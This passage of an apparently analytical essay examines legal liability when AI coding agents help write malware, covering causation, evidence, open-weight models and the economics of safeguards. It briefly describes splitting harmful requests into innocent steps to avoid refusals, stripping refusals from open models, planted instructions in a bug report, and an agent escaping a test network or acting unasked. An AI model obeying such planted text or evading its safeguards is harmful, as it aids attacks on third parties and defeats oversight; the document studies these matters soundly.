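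Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, came closer to testing code. They set 38 novices eight attack tasks, divided into steps, and recorded 101 attempts. Novices with code written by mid-2025 models got about 0.9 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.7). The result of a separate task-by-task comparison was not statistically significant. They also found that models seldom refused a harmful job when it arrived as a series of innocent-looking steps. In case 1, the developer could therefore argue that even a well-trained agent would have helped an extortionist who split up his request.

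Criminals' own forum posts suggest smaller gains. Researchers at three British universities searched a database of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums for discussion of AI since late 2022. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that coding assistants had mostly helped people who were already skilled, and that the major chatbots' safeguards were reducing harm significantly. The researchers were to present this work in June 2026, so it cannot reflect the rise the NCSC saw that autumn. Forum posts also miss people who don't discuss their methods, and Check Point Research observes that the more capable criminals leave far fewer traces there.

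### Whether the attacker would have managed anyway

A civil claimant has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the agent. An average from a trial can show this only if the effect is large relative to the unaided success rate. Suppose 10% of novices can complete an attack unaided and 28% can with AI, a gap of 18 points like the one in RAND's trial. Of every 28 who succeed with AI, about 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that a particular successful novice needed the help is 18 in 28, or 64%, which is enough. If 30% could succeed unaided and 48% with AI, the gap is the same, but the chance falls to 18 in 48, or about 38%, and the claim fails.

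In general, AI has to at least double the success rate before it is more likely than not to have made the difference in a given case. American courts often apply the same arithmetic to claims that a chemical caused an illness. A claimant can make a stronger case with evidence about the individual attacker. For example, messages in which the extortionist admits that he cannot program would help the dental practice more than any experiment measuring AI's effect on success rates.

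The trials also make a different comparison from the one a court needs. RAND's control group had no AI, whereas an extortionist whom one agent refuses can try another. The developer will therefore argue that its own agent made no difference, even if AI in general did. A judge may be reluctant to accept this when the other agents' developers were equally careless, because every developer could then escape liability by pointing to the others. The argument is stronger if the alternative was a free model already on the attacker's computer.

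An agent may save skilled attackers time without giving them any ability they lacked. VoidLink's author might have written the toolkit without help, but probably not in a week. Courts can treat hastening a harm as causing it, though they may then limit damages to the loss caused by the harm happening earlier. If a server was hacked in January but would otherwise have been hacked in August, the damages could be very small.

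### The records a victim would need

Even a strong argument about causation needs a named developer. The relevant records are in several hands:

| Record | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The malware and the victim's system logs | What happened, and when | The victim |
| Account details, payments and login addresses | Who was using the agent | The developer or a reseller |
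| Prompts and replies | What the user asked for, and whether the agent wrote the program | The developer, sometimes the deployer |
| The agent's log of commands and file changes | What the agent did by itself | The user or the deployer |

In case 1, the dental practice has only its own records. It can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a developer to disclose the account behind the attack, but it must first know which developer to ask. It could send the same demand to every large developer, but a judge may consider that an overly speculative search for evidence. The developer may also object that federal privacy law restricts disclosing the contents of stored messages in a civil case, and it is unclear how far that law covers conversations with an AI model.

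The records needed to trace an attack can also be deleted within weeks. Under the companies' published policies in 2025, OpenAI normally kept its monitoring logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic could keep conversations it had flagged as violations for up to two years. If those periods still applied and the practice's investigators took six weeks to find a lead, an unflagged conversation might already be gone. A flagged one would probably survive, and it would be the best evidence that the developer had a warning. While seeking a warrant, American police can require many online services to preserve existing records for 90 days, so reporting the attack promptly may help a later civil claim more than hiring a lawyer would.

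A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, but a developer that has never heard of the dental practice doesn't expect one. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but coding agents generally don't fall in that category. Keeping all conversations for longer would help victims but reduce everyone else's privacy. Keeping only flagged sessions and the agent's commands for a year or so seems a reasonable compromise, since the commands matter most when an agent has done something nobody asked it to do.

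Records can also mislead. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a customer's API key, a password that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such a case, the account details identify a victim rather than the attackers. The illegal resellers the NCSC mentions create a similar problem, because many criminals' requests may arrive through one account. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress a different model had made inside the same target, so investigators could trace one break-in to two developers.

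AI developers can sometimes match malware to their models' output themselves. In 2025 Anthropic found that malware samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code for a Russian-speaking developer. A court could order a similar search if the victim supplied a sample of the malware.

If the search fails, the practice might try to sue several developers together. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy. She could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, each of which would pay in proportion to its sales. But those pills all had the same formula and carried the same risk, whereas coding agents differ in how often they refuse, so a careful developer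 would end up paying for a careless one. The European presumptions in favour of individual claimants help to prove a defect or its effect, but not whose product it was.

Tracing is much easier when nobody is hiding. In case 3, the software company has the agent's log, and the supplier can ask a court for it. The retailer in case 4 can probably find the bug report that contained the planted instructions, even if it never finds out who wrote them. The evidence is therefore better for accidents and deployers' mistakes than for the deliberate crimes most people have in mind when they talk about AI-written malware.

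### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

In case 5 the man ran the model on his own computer, so the developer has no log of his prompts. The only record is on that computer, and he can delete it. Police may recover the whole history if they seize the machine in time, but his former partner cannot seize it herself. A developer could in principle build a hidden mark into the code its model writes, though anyone who controls the model could try to remove the mark.

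The model that wrote the spyware is also an altered version of the one the developer published. The user may have retrained it himself or downloaded a version altered by someone else, often someone using a pseudonym. Check Point's analysts found forum members installing such "uncensored" versions and asking them for ransomware. The developer can say that its original model would have refused, and whoever removed the refusals may be untraceable.

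Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which adds a problem of jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against the English maker of a metal-cutting machine, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. A publisher that releases a model online worldwide could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing if the publisher also sold a service to Americans. A claimant who won would still need to find the publisher's assets in the United States or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

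These difficulties mattered less in early 2026, because criminals had a low opinion of the models. One seller of hacking tools quoted by Check Point Research called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". By November the NCSC partly blamed "cheap, capable open models" for the rise in attacks.

Supporters of publisher liability stress that publication is irreversible. A company that runs its own agent can correct a mistake by closing accounts or adding a filter, and supporters argue that a company that gives up those options by publishing should take more care beforehand. A publisher knows that some users will remove the model's refusals, and it can test how dangerous the model is without them. It may also profit from publication by attracting paying customers, and it may be the only party the victim can identify.

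Opponents answer that the publisher cannot watch its users, and that defenders also benefit from being able to use a model unsupervised. When filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's staff during the July break-in, a model running on the company's own servers was an obvious alternative. Liability might also achieve little if it only deters publishers that courts can reach, since a stalker can download a foreign model just as easily. American researchers and small companies would then lose domestic models, and victims would gain almost nothing.

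Considering causation could narrow the disagreement. The first company to publish a model that can do something no freely available tool could do has plausibly changed what criminals can achieve. Companies that later publish equally capable models change little, and their lawyers can easily show it. A rule of liability for publishing therefore makes most sense for a model that clearly exceeds existing open models in hacking skill. It would rarely help someone like the former partner in case 5, whose stalker could easily have bought ordinary spyware.

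### Attackers who cannot pay

The person most at fault is often judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay the damages a court would award or are beyond the court's reach. American criminal courts regularly order offenders to pay restitution to their victims, but victims often receive little. The US Government Accountability Office found that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution at the end of fiscal year 2016, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. Ransomware gangs do have money, and investigators occasionally recover some of it. In 2021 the Justice Department seized about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid a month earlier.

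Victims and their insurers therefore look for a solvent company with some connection to the attack. This may be the developer, the deployer, the firm that managed the victim's computers, or even the business that let its API key be stolen. Joint liability can make such a company pay the absent criminal's share as well as its own. This is defensible if the company's carelessness helped the criminal, because otherwise an innocent victim bears the loss. But the victim still has to prove that the company committed a legal wrong, however able it is to pay.

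Solvent defendants will also blame the victim where possible, and they can cite the NCSC's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly every incident it has seen.

Many claims are not worth bringing even against a rich defendant. Suppose the practice lost $200,000, and its lawyers put the chance of identifying the right developer at 30% and the chance of then winning at 50%. The claim is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $30,000, which would not pay for the computer experts. The banks in case 4 have a better prospect, because they have millions of dollars at stake and already know whom to sue. (If most victims never sue, developers also feel less pressure to spend money on safeguards.)

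Pursuing the wrongdoers directly is more realistic for a large company. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen its customers' API keys and sold access to its AI image service, along with software for getting around the safeguards. Buyers made abusive images rather than malware, including sexual images of celebrities, but the group's business resembled that of the resellers the NCSC now blames for some attacks. Microsoft could use the CFAA without needing a broad reading of it, because the defendants had deliberately entered its systems with stolen credentials.

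A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure disrupted the service within weeks, but collecting damages from individuals in four jurisdictions is much slower. The dental practice could hardly have got as far as Microsoft did, because Microsoft owned the servers the group had abused, held the logs, and employs a unit of lawyers and investigators for this kind of work.

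## Whether liability makes developers invest in safety

The threat of lawsuits can protect people who never sue. A developer that expects to pay for some of the harm its agent causes has a reason to prevent that harm. A better safeguard protects the dental practice in case 1 even if the practice could not have traced the attack. But the threat has to be large enough to change what the developer does, and a company can also respond by selling less instead of making its product safer. Economists have worked out when to expect each response, mostly for cars, power stations and guns.

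### Taking more care and doing less

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses the example of a shop that delivers goods by van. The shop can prevent accidents by inspecting its vans every morning or by making fewer deliveries. Economists call the first taking more care and the second reducing the activity level. Under negligence, a shop that makes every reasonable inspection pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it need not consider whether each delivery is worth the risk. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it charges more and makes fewer deliveries.

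A developer can take care by using filters, monitoring and sealed test networks. It can reduce its activity by turning customers away, removing features or not releasing a model.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents caused by people who cannot pay for the full loss. A person who takes care costing x has a probability p(x) of causing a loss L, and p(x) falls as x rises. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) × L. But a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, because he cannot lose more than he has. He therefore takes too little care, and may do something dangerous that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Companies can behave in the same way, as in Shavell's hypothetical example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

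In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, people above a certain level of wealth take all the care the law requires, even if they could not pay for the whole loss. Negligence gives them a stronger incentive because taking that care frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

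Shavell treated care as effort, not money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the reverse of his result. A company close to bankruptcy that buys a safeguard is partly spending money its victims would otherwise have collected, which makes the safeguard cheaper for the company's owners. AI safeguards mostly cost money, so Shavell's ranking of the two rules is less likely to hold for small developers than for drivers, whose care is mostly effort.

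None of the remedies Shavell considers is complete. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the average harm it causes, but if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, fully insured customers have no financial reason to take care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also distinguishes between cases where insurers can observe care and cases where they cannot. This is a problem for AI because insurers still know little about how companies use it. A law could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that would exclude some that could easily pay for the harm they cause in an average year. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 would need $2 million in assets to open. A similar rule for AI would favour the largest developers.

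Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has money and can influence the wrongdoer. The extortionist in case 1 may have no assets, but the developer does and can refuse his requests.

### When a supplier should pay for its customers

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models this kind of liability, using guns as its main example. It concludes that customers alone should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they do, because they will then handle the product carefully and pay extra for safety features that reduce their liability. Manufacturers will therefore supply those features without any threat of a lawsuit.

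Customers who cannot pay for the harm a product does have little reason to want a safer one. In the simplest version of the model, where all customers are alike, the best strict liability rule makes the customer pay what he can and the manufacturer pay the rest. The manufacturer then designs a safer product, and the product's price reflects the harm it does.

The result can change when customers differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one values it at $310.01 and does $300 of harm that he cannot pay for. If manufacturers are not liable, competition sets the price at $10 and everyone buys. The harmless customers each gain $2.99, and the harmful customer's purchase produces a net social gain of one cent after subtracting the harm.

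If manufacturers are liable, they must add $3 to the price to cover the average harm per customer. At $13, the harmless customers stop buying. Only harmful customers remain, so the price rises to $310, and they still buy. Liability therefore prevents no harm, and it reduces the total gain for every 100 potential customers from $296.02 to one cent.

Hay and Spier chose these numbers to produce an extreme result, but the problem could arise with coding agents. Doubling the price may make a student who looks for flaws in free software give up, but it will not deter an extortionist who hopes for half a million dollars.

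The example depends on Hay and Spier's assumption that the manufacturer cannot tell harmful customers from harmless ones. It also assumes that the manufacturer cannot make the product safer. A developer that runs its own agent can do some of both, so the example is a weaker argument against liability for that developer than for publishers of open-weight models, who have no control over downloaded copies.

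Hay and Spier also found that liability could make some products too safe. When manufacturers must pay for accidents caused by customers who cannot, they include that expense in the price of an ordinary product. Wealthy customers have to pay for their own accidents anyway and do not want to pay for other people's as well. To attract them, manufacturers offer a product so restricted that only people worried about being sued would choose it. Banks might similarly end up with coding agents that refuse work the banks need.

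### Internet providers and viruses

Lichtman and Posner applied this kind of reasoning to malware, proposing that internet providers be liable, at least to some degree, when subscribers release viruses or carelessly spread them. The people who write viruses are hard to find and rarely have enough money to pay for the damage. In 2004, Lichtman and Posner thought that providers could help limit the spread, for example by comparing a subscriber's traffic with his usual pattern and slowing the connection if someone seemed to have hijacked his computer.

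The proposal rests mainly on the provider's ability to prevent harm. Lichtman and Posner doubted that reducing the number of subscribers would justify liability by itself, because each new subscriber also benefits other people, such as online shops, friends and users of free software. They also thought that the ability to prevent harm did not always justify liability. A telephone company could stop many prank calls by monitoring its customers, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would be too great.

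Critics feared that liable internet providers would disconnect any subscriber who looked risky. Lichtman and Posner replied that restaurants also benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, yet nobody thinks cities should stop enforcing the health code to keep restaurants open. They argued that if liability drives away valuable subscribers, the government should subsidise them. The same argument would support subsidising vetted security researchers' access to coding agents. The argument is sound in principle, but liability could take effect years before any subsidy.

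A working paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) accused Lichtman and Posner of ignoring what internet providers already did, and documented the informal rules they enforced among themselves to prevent and punish the spread of malware. AI developers also ban accounts and publish reports on misuse without a court order. However, internet providers have some power over a careless network because they have to exchange traffic with one another, and a careful AI developer has no comparable power over a careless competitor.

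The developer of a hosted agent can prevent more harm than an internet provider can, because it sees users' requests and not just their traffic. Lichtman and Posner warned courts not to excuse a company for lacking control over its users if it chose a design that prevented such control. That warning would apply to a developer that deleted its logs to avoid leaving evidence, though less clearly to one that published a model for research.

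### A $30 million safeguard

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Malware from a developer's agent does $100 million of harm a year. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would cut the harm to $40 million. It would prevent $60 million of harm for half that amount, so society would be better off with it. Victims successfully claim for only a share of the harm, q, because many cannot trace an attack. If q is 0.4, they recover 40 cents for each dollar they lose.

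If only users are liable, the developer pays nothing for the harm malware causes, so it won't spend $30 million on the safeguard unless customers will pay more for an agent that is less dangerous to third parties.

Under strict liability, the developer pays 100q in damages (in millions of dollars) without the safeguard. With it, the developer pays 30 for the safeguard and 40q in damages for the remaining harm. The developer buys the safeguard if 30 + 40q is less than 100q, which means q must be greater than 0.5.

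Suppose that, under a negligence rule, courts require the safeguard and excuse any developer that has it. The developer then compares 100q with 30 and buys the safeguard if q exceeds 0.3.

| Share of harm leading to successful claims (q) | Developer's cost without the safeguard, either rule | Cost with it, strict liability | Cost with it, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $20 million | $38 million | $30 million |
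| 0.4 | $40 million | $46 million | $30 million |
| 0.6 | $60 million | $54 million | $30 million |

When q is 0.4, the developer buys the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's damages by 60q, because the developer still pays for some of the remaining harm. Under negligence, it reduces them by the full 100q, because a careful developer owes nothing. Shavell described this effect. Under negligence, though, the victims bear all $40 million of the harm that remains once the developer has the safeguard.

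Negligence also lets a careful developer sell an agent that does more harm than good. Suppose the agent earns the developer $50 million a year before these costs, and nobody else benefits from it. The agent costs society $70 million even with the safeguard, so it should not be on sale. The developer pays only $30 million under negligence and keeps selling, but under strict liability with q at 0.6 it would pay $54 million and withdraw the agent.

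But if customers gain another $30 million beyond what they pay, the agent's total benefit is $80 million, and withdrawing it would be a mistake. The developer might be able to keep offering it by raising its price. Mainstream coding agents probably resemble this second version more than the first, since programmers use them for a lot of ordinary work.

### Mistakes, multipliers, caps and lost work

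Courts will sometimes misjudge safeguards. Suppose they excuse one in five developers that lack the safeguard and blame one in five that have it. Let q now be the share of harm for which victims can identify the developer and prove everything except carelessness. The developer expects to pay 80q without the safeguard and 30 + 8q with it, so it buys the safeguard only if q exceeds about 0.42. If courts were wrong half the time, the figures would be 50q and 30 + 20q, and the safeguard would not save the developer money even if q were 1.

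A court may also not know that a better safeguard exists. If it requires only a cheaper measure, a developer that has taken that measure isn't liable for negligence and has no legal reason to adopt the better one. Strict liability doesn't depend on what the court knows about safeguards, which is an advantage when safeguards change every few months.

Multiplying damages can make up for victims who never sue. If q is 0.25, the developer expects to pay $25 million without the safeguard and does not buy it under either rule. If courts multiply each award by four, the developer expects to pay $100 million without the safeguard. With the safeguard, it would pay $70 million under strict liability and $30 million under negligence, so it buys the safeguard under both rules.

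Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who are never caught from those who cannot pay. Multiplying damages can correct for the first problem but is useless against a company with no money. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for bad conduct. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, counted 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008, and argues that such awards are too unpredictable to help companies choose between designs.

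A cap on liability has the opposite effect to a multiplier and can remove the incentive to buy a safeguard. Suppose every victim sues successfully but a statute limits the developer's liability payments to $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer spends $50 million without the safeguard and $70 million with it, including the safeguard's price, so it does not buy the safeguard. Under negligence, it spends $50 million without the safeguard and $30 million with it, so it does. In this example, a cap below $70 million removes the incentive under strict liability, and a cap below $30 million removes it under negligence.

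Rare disasters are harder to deter, even without a cap. Suppose the $100 million a year comes from a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the safeguard cuts that chance to 0.4%. If the developer's whole business is worth $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $12 million a year under strict liability and $20 million under negligence, both less than the $30 million cost. Regulators would have to require the safeguard, or the developer would need an insurer that could check whether the safeguard was in place.

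Lost lawful use matters most to security professionals. Suppose the safeguard also blocks $40 million worth of lawful work, but the developer loses only $5 million in revenue because most of the benefit of that work goes to other people. The safeguard now costs society $70 million and prevents $60 million of harm, so it isn't worth buying. A strictly liable developer will still buy it if q exceeds about 0.58. Negligence does better here if the court hears about the blocked users as well as the injured victim, because a court that counted the lost work would not require the safeguard.

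A safeguard can also move crime elsewhere. If half the attackers it stops use another model to do the same damage, it prevents $30 million of harm instead of $60 million, but the damages the developer owes still fall by the same amount. Liability can therefore make a developer spend money on pushing attackers to competitors' models, and the incentive is greatest where free models are nearly as capable.

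### How users, deployers and developers respond

A rule that makes one party more careful can make another less careful. Lichtman and Posner worried that subscribers would neglect their antivirus software if their internet provider had to pay for every infection. The following table gives the main incentives under each approach to liability, assuming that criminals remain responsible for their crimes and that other parties are liable only if they appear in the first column.

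| Who is liable | Users | Deployers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who intend a crime | Criminals fear prison, but those without money have little fear of damages | Little legal reason to limit an agent's access | Little legal reason to buy safeguards |
| Suppliers that knowingly help | Known criminals lose their accounts | Reason to stop abuse they know about, and to avoid finding more | Reason to act on clear warnings, and to avoid reading others |
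| Careless developers | Some lawful requests fail | Reason to rely on the developer's safeguards | Strong reason to buy what courts require, but not to go further |
| Developers, careful or not | Prices rise, and some security testers lose access | Little reason to take care unless a contract makes them pay | Reason to buy any safeguard that saves more in damages than it costs, and to drop risky customers |
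| Deployers | Employers supervise staff who use agents | Strong reason to limit access and check the agent's work | Reason to improve the model only if deployers notice and will pay more |
| Only developers without a safety certificate | Little change | Little legal reason to limit an agent's access | Strong reason to meet the certificate's terms, but not to exceed them |
| Insured developers, up to a cap | Prices rise to cover premiums | Little change unless they must insure too | Reason to do whatever lowers the premium, and to ignore losses above the cap |

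Whether the law holds the deployer or the developer liable may matter less than the table suggests. Lichtman and Posner point out that if the van driver and the shop can both pay damages and can easily make a contract, they will agree that whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply should do so, whichever of them the law initially holds liable. A large bank and a leading developer could probably reach such an agreement.

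Hay and Spier's argument for making solvent customers solely liable assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is. A small online retailer cannot tell how well an agent resists planted instructions, and it usually accepts standard terms. Holding only the retailer liable therefore gives the developer little reason to improve the model, so some liability should fall on the developer too. If an independent body published test results, retailers could compare agents before they buy.

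### Liability and research spending

Studies of other industries show how companies have responded to liability. The best-known, Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Viscusi and Moore measured each company's legal risk by its spending on liability insurance, and examined whether companies that spent more on insurance did more research.

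Viscusi and Moore estimated that, at the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. They found that it raised spending when those costs were low or moderate but reduced it when they were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid claims over defective designs.

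The study compared different companies instead of following the same ones through a change in the law. Companies that invent more may face more lawsuits because their products are new, so invention could partly explain their liability costs. In his later essay, Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is also more pessimistic than one might expect from the 15% figure, because research spending does not necessarily make products safer. He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked limits on liability in American states to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000.

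For AI, Viscusi and Moore's study gives some support for moderate liability and reason for caution about extreme liability. It does not estimate the level at which liability for software becomes extreme. Developers also already spend heavily on research, and most of it makes models more capable, so a 15% rise in a developer's research budget would be weak evidence of better safeguards.

### What happened to medical implants

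*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) offers a better test by studying a sudden rise in liability risk that few companies had expected. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Companies that sold materials for any kind of implant now had reason to fear lawsuits over products they had neither designed nor made, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

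Galasso and Luo examined US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patenting of non-implant devices. Patenting trends in the two groups had not been diverging before then.

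Patients' fear of implants could also have reduced patenting. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced similar changes in demand but could more easily buy materials abroad. American implant patenting fell even relative to foreign patenting. Approvals of new devices also fell, but the materials suppliers' own patenting did not, presumably because implants were a small part of their business.

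In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though they did not subtract the benefits of fewer faulty implants.

A leading AI model is similar in that thousands of businesses build on it for many purposes, and security work probably brings in a small part of its developer's revenue. If one lawsuit over malware could cost more than years of that revenue, the developer may stop serving security firms instead of improving its safeguards. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, particularly if many of the large suppliers' customers are small businesses likely to go bankrupt when sued.

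However, DuPont sold a raw material and had little influence over how Vitek designed a jaw implant, whereas a developer can change how its model behaves and monitor how customers use it. The 1998 exemption also covered only suppliers that took no part in the design, so a developer whose agent writes and runs the malware would have difficulty qualifying for a similar exemption.

An earlier study by the same economists suggests that liability does not always have such wide effects. It found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors became less interested in buying safer equipment. Liability for deployers might similarly create demand for tools that monitor agents.

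Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new products at leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, the sued company and its competitors introduced fewer products in the same category. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. Lawsuits over coding agents might therefore delay some releases without reducing research. But they might affect more of a developer's products, because developers often use the same model for all of them, while a device company can keep a troubled heart valve separate from its other products.

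### Breach-notification laws

The closest evidence from computer security comes from state laws that require organizations to notify people of data breaches. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had adopted such laws, at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

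The researchers used identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They split the data into half-years, which gave 16 observations for each of the 50 states, or 800 in total. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, unemployment, income, population and other fraud. In an earlier version, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7%, so the published estimate did not depend much on the revisions.

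These laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. Companies might improve their security to avoid embarrassment and the cost of notifying customers, or customers might protect themselves by closing accounts and freezing their credit. Romanosky and colleagues measured the total effect, so their result does not show how much more companies spent on security. Many victims also never learn how a thief got their details. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

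Even a modest reduction is encouraging for people who want AI developers to report incidents, since notification is usually much cheaper than paying damages. But someone who learns that an agent has escaped from a test network can do much less than a customer who can change a password or card number after a data breach, so an AI reporting law would depend more on pressure from regulators, customers and investors.

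### The missing evidence on AI

No study yet appears to measure whether liability changes what AI developers spend on safety. Developers do not publish this spending in a form that outsiders can compare. It is also hard to define, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more accurately, may make the model both safer and more profitable. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but it also faced angry customers, regulators and politicians, so this case does not show what effect the threat of damages alone would have had.

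Researchers have used differences between states to study data breaches and doctors, but this approach will help less with AI because a developer usually offers the same model everywhere. A local law can even backfire when a product is uniform. Galasso and Luo describe a 2018 study in which Eric Helland and colleagues argued that making drug companies more liable in one small state could increase sales of a risky drug there. A small state barely affects the national price, and its doctors have less reason to be cautious if they expect the manufacturer to pay. Similarly, if a small state moved liability from deployers to developers, its businesses might give agents more access, and the developers might change nothing.

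The European Union is large enough to affect what developers do, so its new product liability directive offers a better test. Researchers could compare refusal rates, prices and access to security features in Europe and elsewhere before and after the new rules apply. This comparison would miss any safeguard that a developer introduced worldwide, and the cause of any change would be harder to identify because other European AI rules are taking effect gradually. Records showing when a developer approved a safeguard, and what reasons its lawyers and engineers gave, would be better evidence. Some of those records may become public through the lawsuits against OpenAI.
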